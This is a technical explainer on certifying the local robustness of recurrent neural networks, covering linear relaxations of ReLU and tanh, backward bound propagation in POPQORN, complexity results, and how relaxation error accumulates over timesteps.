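# Certifying the local robustness of recurrent neural networks by splitting pre-activation intervals

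## What a robustness certificate for a recurrent network guarantees

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one piece at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. Such networks classify pen strokes, speech, sensor traces and text. As with other neural networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice may alter the predicted class. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one given input, no change within a stated size limit can alter the predicted class.

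*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu et al., 2019) introduced the first method for certifying recurrent networks with guaranteed bounds. Verifiers, the programs that compute certificates, can scale beyond very small networks if they replace the curved or kinked functions inside the network with straight lines. This makes the computation faster but the answer less precise, often too imprecise to certify an input that is in fact robust. One remedy is to divide the problem into cases in which the straight lines fit better.

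### The network and its unrolled form

The simplest design, which the literature calls the vanilla recurrent network, takes a sequence of $m$ frames $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$. A frame is a vector of numbers: a strip of an image, say, or one movement of a pen. At each timestep $t$ the network computes

$$y^{(t)} = W^{aa} a^{(t-1)} + W^{ax} x^{(t)} + b^{a}, \qquad a^{(t)} = \sigma(y^{(t)}).$$

The vector $a^{(t)}$ is the hidden state, with one entry per hidden neuron, and $y^{(t)}$ holds the pre-activations, the numbers that enter the activation function $\sigma$. Training fixes the matrices $W^{aa}$ and $W^{ax}$ and the vector $b^{a}$. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero; tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped curves. After the last frame the network reads off one score per class,

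$$F(X) = W^{fa} a^{(m)} + b^{f},$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. (LSTM cells, a popular elaboration, also multiply such functions together.)

Substituting the equation for $a^{(1)}$ into the one for $y^{(2)}$, and so on up to $m$, unrolls the loop into a deep network with $m$ hidden layers. It differs from an ordinary deep network in that every layer uses the same weights and receives a new frame. Methods for deep feed-forward networks therefore carry over in principle, but even a modest recurrent network becomes large once unrolled. The widest image classifier tested in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) has 128 hidden neurons and reads up to 32 frames, which makes up to 4,096 pairs of neuron and timestep. The verifier needs separate bounds for each pair, even though the weights are shared, because the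 same neuron receives different values at different timesteps.

### Local robustness when every frame can move

Take a clean sequence $X_0$ and let $j$ be the class that the network predicts for it. The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ limits how far each frame may move:

$$\|x^{(k)} - x_0^{(k)}\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, m.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies how distance is measured. With $p = 2$ it is Euclidean length, with $p = 1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. An adversary may change all the frames at once and coordinate the changes. The network is locally robust at $X_0$ if $F_j(X) > F_i(X)$ for every other class $i$ and every sequence $X$ within these limits.

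A robustness certificate covers only one input and small perturbations of it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also considered global robustness, which compares inputs across the whole domain, but proved it only for small networks. The certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, even if that class is wrong. Lin and Hong ran their verifier on the first 50 samples of each test set without checking whether the network had classified them correctly, so some of their certificates may well be for misclassified inputs. The guarantee also depends on which perturbations are allowed. Ko and colleagues' method handles both equal noise on every frame, which they say resembles camera noise, and changes to a single word with the others held fixed, which they consider more suitable for text.

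The per-frame limit has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If every frame uses its full Euclidean allowance, the change to the sequence as a whole has length

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \dots + \varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon.$$

If each of $m$ frames can change by up to $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm, the whole sequence can change by up to $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon$ (for a general $\ell_p$ norm, the factor is $m^{1/p}$). With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, an image cut into 8 frames can change by up to 0.14 in total, and the same image cut into 32 frames by up to 0.28. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, the network must therefore withstand larger total changes on longer sequences, and we should expect even a perfect verifier to certify fewer inputs. Differences in success rate between sequence lengths combine this effect with any precision the verifier loses over time.

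Ko and colleagues' measurements can be used to roughly separate the two. They trained vanilla networks with 32 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 4, 7 or 14 timesteps. For each number of timesteps, they recorded the average radius their verifier could certify and the average radius at which an attack succeeded. The columns with the factor $\sqrt{m}$ convert those Euclidean radii into total allowances.

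| Frames $m$ | Certified radius | Certified × √m | Attack radius | Attack × √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2026 | 0.41 | 1.3768 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 0.1045 | 0.28 | 1.0300 | 2.73 |
| 14 | 0.0493 | 0.18 | 0.7577 | 2.84 |

The attack radius falls by almost half from 4 frames to 14, about what the $\sqrt{m}$ factor predicts, and the corresponding total allowance hardly changes. The certified radius falls much faster, and its total allowance shrinks by more than half. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, cutting an image into more frames does not enlarge the set of permitted images, yet the certified radius still dropped from 0.0190 to 0.0083, while attacks succeeded at average radii between 0.24 and 0.29 for all three lengths. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the three networks were trained separately and attacks are an imperfect gauge of true robustness, but most of the decline in the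 certified radius looks like the verifier's loss of precision.

### Failing to find an attack, and proving that none exists

An attack searches the permitted region for a sequence that changes the prediction. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running that sequence through the network. A failed search shows very little, because it has tried only a few of the infinitely many sequences in the region. A certificate has to cover all of them. For a given input, the true robust radius is therefore at least the largest certified radius and at most the size of the smallest successful attack. In the 14-frame row above, the average true radius lies between 0.0493 and 0.7577, which differ by a factor of about 15.

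An estimate of robustness can be too high, though it may look more informative than either bound. Ko and colleagues computed one such estimate, the CLEVER-RNN score, which uses the network's gradients to estimate how large a perturbation must be to succeed. For a 14-frame network with 64 hidden neurons and $\ell_1$ perturbations, the score averaged 2.60, while attacks succeeded at an average radius of 2.11. So for at least some inputs, the estimate exceeded the size of a perturbation already known to work.

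To obtain a certificate, a verifier computes a lower bound $\gamma_j^L$ on the score of the predicted class and an upper bound $\gamma_i^U$ on every other score, each valid for all permitted sequences. The margin is

$$\gamma_j^L - \max_{i \ne j} \gamma_i^U .$$

A positive margin certifies robustness, because the predicted class wins even in the worst case that the bounds allow. A negative margin leaves robustness undecided. Suppose two classes have scores $h + 0.1$ and $h$, where $h$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The first class always wins by 0.1, but the best possible lower bound on its score is 0.1 and the best possible upper bound on its rival's is 1, so the margin is −0.9. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formulates the problem as bounding the difference between the two scores directly. This fixes the example but does not remove the looseness that comes from inside the network.

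Two words describe how far to trust a verifier. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, with either a certificate or a counterexample. Lin and Hong describe their own procedure as sound but incomplete: when it gives up, the input may be non-robust, or the bounds may be too loose, or the budget for further work may have run out. The count of certified inputs is thus a lower bound on the count of robust ones. (The vocabulary for errors is a small trap. Lin and Hong call a robust input without a certificate a false negative; the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts the same event as a false alarm, a false positive.)

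Soundness matters most in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the field's annual contest, which awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer, so one unsound verdict cancels fifteen correct ones. The rules also bring out a limit of the guarantee. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, which can change the outcome very close to a decision boundary. It is therefore safest to read a certificate with a tiny positive margin as a theorem about the network in exact arithmetic.

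### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier must bound each neuron before it can bound the scores. A neuron's pre-activation interval $[l, u]$ at one timestep gives proven lower and upper limits on the input to its activation function. For ReLU, an interval wholly above or wholly below zero causes no difficulty, since the neuron passes its input on unchanged in the first case and outputs 0 in the second. The difficult case is a cross-zero neuron, which many authors call unstable. Its interval has a negative lower end and a positive upper end, and some permitted sequences switch it on while others switch it off.

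Once every cross-zero neuron is fixed as on or off, the whole ReLU network is linear. If the permitted region also has flat sides, as with $\ell_\infty$, a linear program can quickly decide whether that combination of settings allows a counterexample. But $k$ such neurons can have $2^k$ combinations, and Katz and colleagues argued that no general shortcut is likely. They encoded 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true and false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses, as a question about a ReLU network, and concluded that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think impossible. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in their proof. In the repaired proof, the hard part is choosing a setting for each ReLU. Certification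 requires showing that no counterexample exists, so it belongs to the complementary class coNP and is no easier.

Verification is already hard without recurrence. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved it coNP-hard for a single hidden layer with one output, over any input region that contains a small solid ball. A recurrent network that reads one frame already has that form. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied what repetition can add, using ReLU networks only four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output, with no new frames. Deciding whether such a network ever reaches a given region is NP-complete if the problem's size grows with the number of steps, as it does after unrolling. The problem is far harder if the step limit is written in binary, where a short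 numeral can represent a huge count, and undecidable if there is no limit. A classifier that reads a sequence of given length falls under the first and easiest of these cases. For tanh and sigmoid, the exact question falls outside the usual complexity classes, and Bournez and colleagues proved NP-completeness for a version with a small tolerance.

Verification usually takes less work than the worst case. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, settled most of its queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, and in those queries it never nested more than 69 case distinctions. But one of its local robustness proofs took 14,560 seconds (about four hours), and the unrolled network above has 4,096 ReLUs. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a certified radius within a constant fraction of the true one.

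Scalable verifiers enclose each activation function between two straight lines over its pre-activation interval, forming a linear envelope. For example, over the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and then rises with slope 1 to reach 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, so its value at 0 is 0.5, where the true output is 0. For the lower line, Lin and Hong use the parallel through the origin, whose value at −1 is −0.5, which ReLU can never produce. The verifier must account for every value between the lines, and this looseness is called the relaxation error. Over an interval from 0.2 to 1, ReLU has no relaxation error because it is a straight line there. Tanh and sigmoid are curved over every interval, so their envelopes always leave some error, often a large one when the interval straddles zero.

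In a feed-forward network, the band around a neuron passes through the remaining layers once. In a recurrent network, the matrix $W^{aa}$ carries the band around $a^{(1)}$ into $y^{(2)}$, where it can widen the intervals. Wider intervals generally mean looser envelopes for $a^{(2)}$, and the same matrix then carries that looseness into $y^{(3)}$.

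## Carrying linear bounds through the timesteps, 2019

POPQORN (Propagated-output Quantified Robustness for RNNs), the verifier of Ko and colleagues, follows these bands through time by expressing them as linear functions of the input frames. It covers vanilla recurrent networks and two gated designs (LSTMs and GRUs), for which it encloses products of activations between planes instead of lines. Most of its method comes from two feed-forward verifiers of 2018. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented Fast-Lin, which works only for ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised it to CROWN, which accepts any activation function that two straight lines can enclose, including tanh and sigmoid. Both methods are designed for networks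 whose whole input enters at the bottom layer, so they do not apply directly to an unrolled recurrent network.

All three methods start from a class score, which is a weighted sum of activations, and replace each activation by one of its two enclosing lines. This gives a bound in terms of the previous layer's activations. They repeat this step until the bound depends only on the inputs. The largest value of a linear function over the permitted region has a simple formula, so the methods don't need an optimisation solver. Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of a linear program, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge.

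### The envelope of a ReLU neuron

Let $v$ be the pre-activation of a cross-zero neuron, with interval $[l, u]$ and $l < 0 < u$. Fast-Lin encloses ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v \;\le\; \max(v, 0) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v - l).$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Subtracting one from the other gives a vertical gap of

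$$\frac{-lu}{u-l},$$

which is the same for every $v$. For the interval from −1 to 1 the gap is 0.5. It is always smaller than both $u$ and $|l|$, so an interval from −0.01 to 1 causes a gap of less than 0.01. For a given width, the gap is largest when zero lies in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the width.

The smallest convex region around this piece of ReLU is the triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. Its area is $-lu/2$, half the area between Fast-Lin's parallel lines. It has the same upper edge, but its lower boundary is ReLU itself, which consists of two straight pieces. A linear-programming solver can use both lower pieces at once. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues found that the full linear-programming method raised the average certified radius only from 0.0309 to 0.0319 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but from 0.63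 to 0.92 under the $\ell_2$ norm. However, on their networks, Fast-Lin and a companion method ran between 33 and 14,000 times faster than the linear-programming methods.

Backward bound propagation can carry only one lower line per neuron per pass. Any line $\alpha v$ with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ is valid. A steeper line would rise above ReLU for positive $v$, and a line with negative slope would rise above it for negative $v$. Zhang and colleagues choose $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. Over the interval from −1 to 3, Fast-Lin's parallel lines enclose an area of 3. A lower line of slope 1 reduces that to 2, and the triangle has an area of 1.5. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the adaptive choice increased the average certified radius by 19 to 26 per cent over Fast-Lin, but took roughly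 twice the computing time.

A later variant, α-CROWN, optimises the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound, as LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. The top two tools in two successive rounds of the annual verification contest build on α-CROWN. However, Lin and Hong still use Fast-Lin's parallel lines for recurrent networks in 2026.

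### Tangents and chords for tanh and sigmoid

Tanh and sigmoid curve upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right of it. A chord, the line joining two points of a graph, lies above an upward-curving piece and below a downward-curving one. A tangent lies on the opposite side. Zhang and colleagues use these two facts to build the envelopes:

| Pre-activation interval | Upper line | Lower line |
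|---|---|---|
| Below zero, $u \le 0$ | Chord through both end-points | Tangent at any point of the interval |
| Above zero, $l \ge 0$ | Tangent at any point of the interval | Chord through both end-points |
| Across zero, $l < 0 < u$ | Line from the left end-point that touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$ | Line from the right end-point that touches the curve at some $d \le 0$ |

For an interval across zero, the point of contact of the upper line satisfies

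$$\frac{\sigma(d) - \sigma(l)}{d - l} = \sigma'(d).$$

The left side of the equation is the slope of the line from the left end-point to the point at $d$, and the right side is the slope of the curve at $d$. The equation has no closed-form solution for tanh or sigmoid, so the verifier finds $d$ by binary search. If the solution lies beyond $u$, the chord through both end-points is a valid upper line. The verifier finds the lower line the same way, with the two end-points exchanged.

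For tanh over the interval from −1 to 1, the upper line touches the curve near $d = 0.46$ and has a slope of about 0.82. By symmetry, the lower line has the same slope, and the gap between them is about 0.11, compared with 0.5 for ReLU. Over the interval from −3 to 3, the gap grows to about 0.65, roughly six times as large for an interval three times as wide. For ReLU, tripling both ends of the interval only triples the gap. Smooth activations thus have a smaller error on narrow intervals around zero, but this relative advantage shrinks quickly as the intervals widen.

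The extra work per neuron is modest. Zhang and colleagues measured an overhead of about 20 per cent for smooth activations in feed-forward networks. On three-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average $\ell_2$ radius of 0.27 with tanh and 0.51 with ReLU. The networks were trained separately, so the difference may come from their actual robustness as much as from the envelopes.

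### From the class score back to the first frame

The derivation for two timesteps contains everything needed for longer sequences. Suppose for now that the intervals are known. Write the two lines for neuron $r$ at timestep $t$ as

$$\alpha_{L,r}^{(t)} v + \beta_{L,r}^{(t)} \;\le\; \sigma(v) \;\le\; \alpha_{U,r}^{(t)} v + \beta_{U,r}^{(t)}, \qquad l_r^{(t)} \le v \le u_r^{(t)}.$$

For a cross-zero ReLU neuron with parallel lines, both slopes are $u/(u-l)$, the lower intercept is 0 and the upper intercept is the gap $-lu/(u-l)$. The aim is an upper bound on the score of class $j$,

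$$F_j(X) = W^{fa}_{j,:}\,\sigma(y^{(2)}) + b^f_j .$$

Row $j$ of the output matrix, $W^{fa}_{j,:}$, is the vector $c^{(2)}$ of backward coefficients at timestep 2. Its entry $c^{(2)}_r$ is the weight of neuron $r$'s activation in the score.

**Choosing a line.** If a coefficient is positive, the score is largest when the activation is largest, so the upper line gives a valid upper bound. If the coefficient is negative, multiplication reverses the inequality, and the lower line is the right one. With a coefficient of −2 and an activation between 0.1 and 0.4, for example, the product is at most −0.2, and that value comes from the activation's lower limit. The rule is therefore

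$$(\lambda^{(t)}_r, \delta^{(t)}_r) = \begin{cases} (\alpha^{(t)}_{U,r},\, \beta^{(t)}_{U,r}) & \text{if } c^{(t)}_r \ge 0,\\[2pt] (\alpha^{(t)}_{L,r},\, \beta^{(t)}_{L,r}) & \text{if } c^{(t)}_r < 0. \end{cases}$$

Multiply each coefficient by its chosen slope to get a new row $\Lambda^{(t)}$ with entries $c^{(t)}_r \lambda^{(t)}_r$, and collect the intercepts in the single number $\eta^{(t)} = \sum_r c^{(t)}_r \delta^{(t)}_r$. At timestep 2 this gives

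$$F_j(X) \le \Lambda^{(2)} y^{(2)} + \eta^{(2)} + b^f_j .$$

**Stepping back in time.** The pre-activation $y^{(2)}$ is itself a linear function of the previous hidden state and the current frame. Substituting its definition yields

$$F_j(X) \le \Lambda^{(2)} W^{aa} a^{(1)} + \Lambda^{(2)} W^{ax} x^{(2)} + \Lambda^{(2)} b^a + \eta^{(2)} + b^f_j .$$

The frame $x^{(2)}$ now appears directly and needs no more work. The activation vector $a^{(1)} = \sigma(y^{(1)})$ still contains the nonlinear function, with the coefficients $c^{(1)} = \Lambda^{(2)} W^{aa}$ in front of it. The expression has the same form as the original score, so the sign rule applies again, this time to the signs of $c^{(1)}$. After the second substitution only the fixed initial state $a^{(0)}$ and the two frames remain:

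$$F_j^U(X) = \Lambda^{(1)} W^{aa} a^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda^{(t)} W^{ax} x^{(t)} + \Lambda^{(t)} b^a + \eta^{(t)}\right) + b^f_j .$$

**Maximising over the perturbations.** Write each frame as its clean value plus a change $d^{(t)}$ with $\|d^{(t)}\|_p \le \varepsilon$. For any row of weights $w$, Hölder's inequality states that

$$w\,d^{(t)} \le \|w\|_q\,\|d^{(t)}\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

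and some permitted change attains this value. The norm with index $q$ is the dual norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ are each other's. If every coordinate of a frame can change by $\varepsilon$, for instance, the adversary moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign and gains $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Applying this to both frames gives the number that the certificate needs:

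$$\gamma_j^U = \Lambda^{(1)} W^{aa} a^{(0)} + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda^{(t)} W^{ax} x_0^{(t)} + \varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(t)} W^{ax}\|_q + \Lambda^{(t)} b^a + \eta^{(t)}\right) + b^f_j .$$

The lower bound $\gamma_j^L$ comes from a separate backward pass that uses the lower line for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones, and subtracts the dual-norm terms instead of adding them. For $m$ timesteps, the recursion $c^{(t-1)} = \Lambda^{(t)} W^{aa}$ runs $m$ times and the sums extend to $m$. Each frame has its own dual-norm term, so the radius can differ between frames and can be zero for frames that an adversary cannot perturb.

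Fast-Lin's parallel lines make the role of relaxation error especially clear. The upper and lower lines of each neuron then have equal slopes, so both backward passes produce the same coefficients and the two linear bounds differ only by a constant:

$$F_j^U(X) - F_j^L(X) = \sum_{t}\sum_{r\ \text{cross-zero}} |c^{(t)}_r|\;\frac{-\,l^{(t)}_r u^{(t)}_r}{u^{(t)}_r - l^{(t)}_r}.$$

A neuron thus contributes its gap multiplied by the size of its backward coefficient, so a moderate interval at an influential neuron can loosen the bound more than a wide interval at a neuron that hardly affects the score. The formula understates a neuron's full effect, because the gap can also widen the intervals at later timesteps.

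Ko and colleagues bound each score separately. To bound the difference between two scores, one only has to change the starting row from $W^{fa}_{j,:}$ to $W^{fa}_{j,:} - W^{fa}_{i,:}$. Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both recommend bounding the difference for feed-forward networks.

### Finding the intervals, one timestep after another

The derivation took the pre-activation intervals as known. At timestep 1 they are easy to compute. The initial state is fixed, which makes each pre-activation a linear function of the first frame, and Hölder's inequality gives the exact interval:

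$$W^{aa}_{r,:} a^{(0)} + W^{ax}_{r,:} x_0^{(1)} + b^a_r \;\pm\; \varepsilon\,\|W^{ax}_{r,:}\|_q .$$

These intervals determine the envelopes at timestep 1. For timestep 2, the verifier bounds each pre-activation as if it were an output score. It starts with row $r$ of $W^{aa}$ as the backward coefficients, then substitutes the envelopes from timestep 1 to get an upper and a lower bound. The verifier continues forwards to the end of the sequence, working back to timestep 1 for each new interval, so timestep 3 needs two substitutions and timestep 4 needs three.

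From timestep 2 onwards, the intervals are wider than necessary because they are computed from the envelopes instead of the true activation function. They are still valid, meaning that they contain every value a permitted sequence can produce. If an interval left out such a value, the two lines might not enclose the activation there, and the certificate could be false.

Restarting the backward calculation at every timestep makes the total computation grow with the square of the number of layers. For a feed-forward network with $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, Zhang and colleagues give it as $O(m^2 n^3)$. Interval arithmetic would need less computation because it passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron to the next layer. But it doesn't track which inputs produced those bounds, so it can't account for two effects of the same input cancelling. LeCates and Wu's tool combines the two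 methods. It first uses a quick pass of interval arithmetic to find the ReLU neurons whose pre-activations cannot cross zero, then uses backward passes to tighten the intervals of the others.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with a single hidden ReLU neuron, one input number per frame, and no biases. Let $W^{ax} = 1$, $W^{aa} = -1$ and $a^{(0)} = 0$, and let the score be $F = a^{(2)}$. The clean frames are $0$ and $0.25$, and each may change by up to 1.

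At timestep 1 the pre-activation equals the frame, so its interval runs from −1 to 1 and the parallel lines give

$$0.5\,x^{(1)} \;\le\; a^{(1)} \;\le\; 0.5\,x^{(1)} + 0.5 .$$

At timestep 2 the pre-activation is $y^{(2)} = -a^{(1)} + x^{(2)}$. Because $a^{(1)}$ has a negative coefficient, the upper bound on $y^{(2)}$ uses the lower line for $a^{(1)}$: $y^{(2)} \le -0.5\,x^{(1)} + x^{(2)} \le 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75$. Similarly, the upper line gives a lower bound of −1.75. But $y^{(2)}$ never exceeds 1.25, since $a^{(1)}$ cannot be negative, so the error at timestep 1 has widened the interval at timestep 2.

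The second envelope has slope 0.5 and a gap of 0.875. Substituting backwards gives

$$F \;\le\; 0.5\,y^{(2)} + 0.875 \;=\; -0.5\,a^{(1)} + 0.5\,x^{(2)} + 0.875 \;\le\; -0.25\,x^{(1)} + 0.5\,x^{(2)} + 0.875 .$$

The right-hand side equals 1 at the clean frames, and the perturbations can add 0.25 and 0.5, so the certified upper bound on the score is 1.75. The true maximum is 1.25. The corresponding lower bound is −0.875, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

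If the lower line at timestep 1 has slope $\alpha$, the upper end of the second interval and the upper bound on the score both become $1.25 + \alpha$. Slope 0 gives the exact answer and slope 1 gives 2.25. Yet all these lines enclose the same area, because the interval is centred on zero, and Zhang and colleagues' rule picks slope 1 in a tie. Slope 1 can also be the better choice. Suppose a second neuron with bias 1 adds its activation, $x^{(1)} + 1$, to $y^{(2)}$. Then $y^{(2)}$ contains $x^{(1)} + 1 - a^{(1)}$, which is at most 1, and only slope 1 gives that limit exactly. Minimising the area is a sensible guess, but it considers one neuron at a time, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network.

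### How much POPQORN could certify

POPQORN finds a certified radius for an input by binary search. It tries a value of $\varepsilon$, computes all the intervals and bounds, then raises $\varepsilon$ if the margin is positive or lowers it if not. The search is necessary because every envelope also depends on $\varepsilon$, so the largest certifiable radius has no closed formula. The radius against all attacks is the smallest of the radii against the individual rival classes.

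Ko and colleagues' main experiment used twelve MNIST classifiers, seven vanilla networks and five LSTMs, with 4, 7 or 14 frames and between 32 and 128 hidden neurons. The baselines were an attack and an estimate. The attack adapted the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a successful perturbation by optimisation and then tries to shrink it. Its result is the size of the largest change to any one frame.

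The estimate, called the CLEVER-RNN score, divides the predicted class's lead on the clean input by the sum of the largest gradients found for each frame, which measures how fast that lead can shrink. The score would be a valid lower bound if it used the true largest gradients, but CLEVER estimates them from samples and can miss the steepest places. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the average score exceeded the average size of a successful attack for five of the twelve networks, all of which had 7 or 14 frames.

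The next table gives the average radius at which attacks succeeded divided by the average radius that POPQORN certified. A value of 1 would mean that the two bounds are equal.

| Network | Frames | Hidden neurons | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 4 | 32 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Vanilla | 4 | 64 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Vanilla | 4 | 128 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 14.6 |
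| Vanilla | 7 | 32 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| Vanilla | 7 | 64 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 20.3 |
| Vanilla | 14 | 32 | 11.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 |
| Vanilla | 14 | 64 | 13.4 | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| LSTM | 4 | 32 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| LSTM | 4 | 64 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| LSTM | 4 | 128 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 15.2 |
| LSTM | 7 | 32 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 14 | 32 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 31.8 |

The certified radius was about 4 to 38 times smaller than the attack radius. This ratio depends much less on network width than on sequence length. In vanilla networks with 4 frames, going from 32 to 128 hidden neurons raised the certified $\ell_2$ radius from 0.20 to 0.28 and the attack radius from 1.38 to 2.17, so the wider networks look more robust and the ratio rises only slightly. The LSTM results are about as good as those for vanilla networks, which is a little surprising given the more complicated cells. However, the LSTMs took far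 more computing. On a server with 16 GPUs, 1,000 samples took about four hours with 4 frames and a day with 14 frames. The remaining experiments could finish in about ten hours on a single GPU.

A large ratio could mean weak attacks or loose certificates. Weng and colleagues tested both on feed-forward networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. On the two-layer MNIST network, the exact $\ell_\infty$ distance averaged 0.078. Attacks found counterexamples at an average distance of 0.081, while Fast-Lin certified only 0.031. On the three-layer network, attacks overshot the exact distance by 19 per cent and Fast-Lin certified a third of it. Nobody has comparable exact distances for Ko and colleagues' recurrent networks, but if attacks work about as well there, most of the gap in the table comes from loose certificates.

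*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) compared its method, Prover, with POPQORN on an MNIST LSTM with 7 frames and 32 hidden units, and found Prover more precise at every frame. But POPQORN remained a common reference point, and Lin and Hong used it as their baseline in 2026.

Ko and colleagues also used their certificates to compare parts of an input, by letting one frame change while the others stayed fixed. They did this for LSTMs that read handwritten digits as a sequence of pen movements. In a "4", the movements near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second had small certified radii, which fits their importance for the shape. Later movements generally had larger radii than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each movement shifts only the points that come after it. Part of the trend may also come from the verifier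 rather than the network, because a change to a late frame passes through fewer timesteps, and so through fewer envelopes, before it reaches the score.

The last experiment applied the same idea to LSTMs that sort questions by the type of answer they ask for. The three words with the smallest radii included "name" in one question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. The radius measures distance between word embeddings, the vectors the network uses to represent words. A certificate therefore covers replacing a word only if the new word's vector lies within the certified distance of the old one's.

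## How relaxation error accumulates, and the attempts to avoid it, 2019 to 2025

With parallel ReLU lines, each cross-zero neuron widens the distance between the two linear bounds on a score by its gap times the size of its backward coefficient. How much an error at an early timestep matters by the end of the sequence therefore depends on these coefficients. Lin and Hong describe the recurrence as amplifying these errors, and their worked example treats a cross-zero neuron at timestep 1 as more harmful than one at timestep 2. This follows from the algebra for some networks but not for others.

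### The product of recurrent matrices

Let $D^{(t)}$ be the diagonal matrix of envelope slopes at timestep $t$. Its entries are 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and $u/(u-l)$ for a cross-zero neuron. Applying the backward recursion from the last timestep down to $t$ then gives

$$c^{(t)} = W^{fa}_{j,:}\; D^{(m)} W^{aa}\; D^{(m-1)} W^{aa} \cdots D^{(t+1)} W^{aa}.$$

An error at timestep $t$ thus passes through $m-t$ copies of the same recurrent matrix, with a set of slopes before each copy.

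In a network with one hidden neuron and a recurrent weight of 1.5, the slopes determine whether an error grows or shrinks. If the slope is 0.8 at every timestep, as for an interval from −1 to 4, each step multiplies the coefficient by 1.2. In a sequence of 32 frames, an error at the first timestep passes through 31 steps and grows by a factor of $1.2^{31}$, about 285. If the slope is 0.5, as for any interval centred on zero, the factor per step is 0.75 and the same error shrinks to about 0.0001 times its original size. The error stays the same size at a slope of 2/3, which occurs when the upper end of the interval is twice as far from zero as the lower end.

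Suppose also that the gap has the same size $g$ at every timestep, and that the score is the last activation. With slope 0.8, the bounds end up about 1,700$g$ apart, and the first five timesteps account for 60 per cent of that. With slope 0.5, they end up $4g$ apart, and the last five timesteps account for 76 per cent, so it isn't always best to remove an early error first.

With many neurons, the spectral norm of $W^{aa}$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, takes the place of the weight. No slope exceeds 1, so if the spectral norm is below 1, the coefficients shrink at every step back in time and early errors fade. If it is above 1, the coefficients may grow, but only if they keep pointing in directions that the matrix stretches and the neurons involved have slopes near 1. A neuron that is always off has slope 0, so no earlier error passes through it.

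Positive and negative weights can also cancel, because the recursion keeps their signs until the end. For instance, a two-neuron matrix that rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.85 has entries of 0.6 and −0.6. Each step shrinks the vector of backward coefficients to at most 0.85 of its length. Interval arithmetic uses only the absolute values of the weights, so it can multiply the interval widths by 1.2 per step if the neurons are on.

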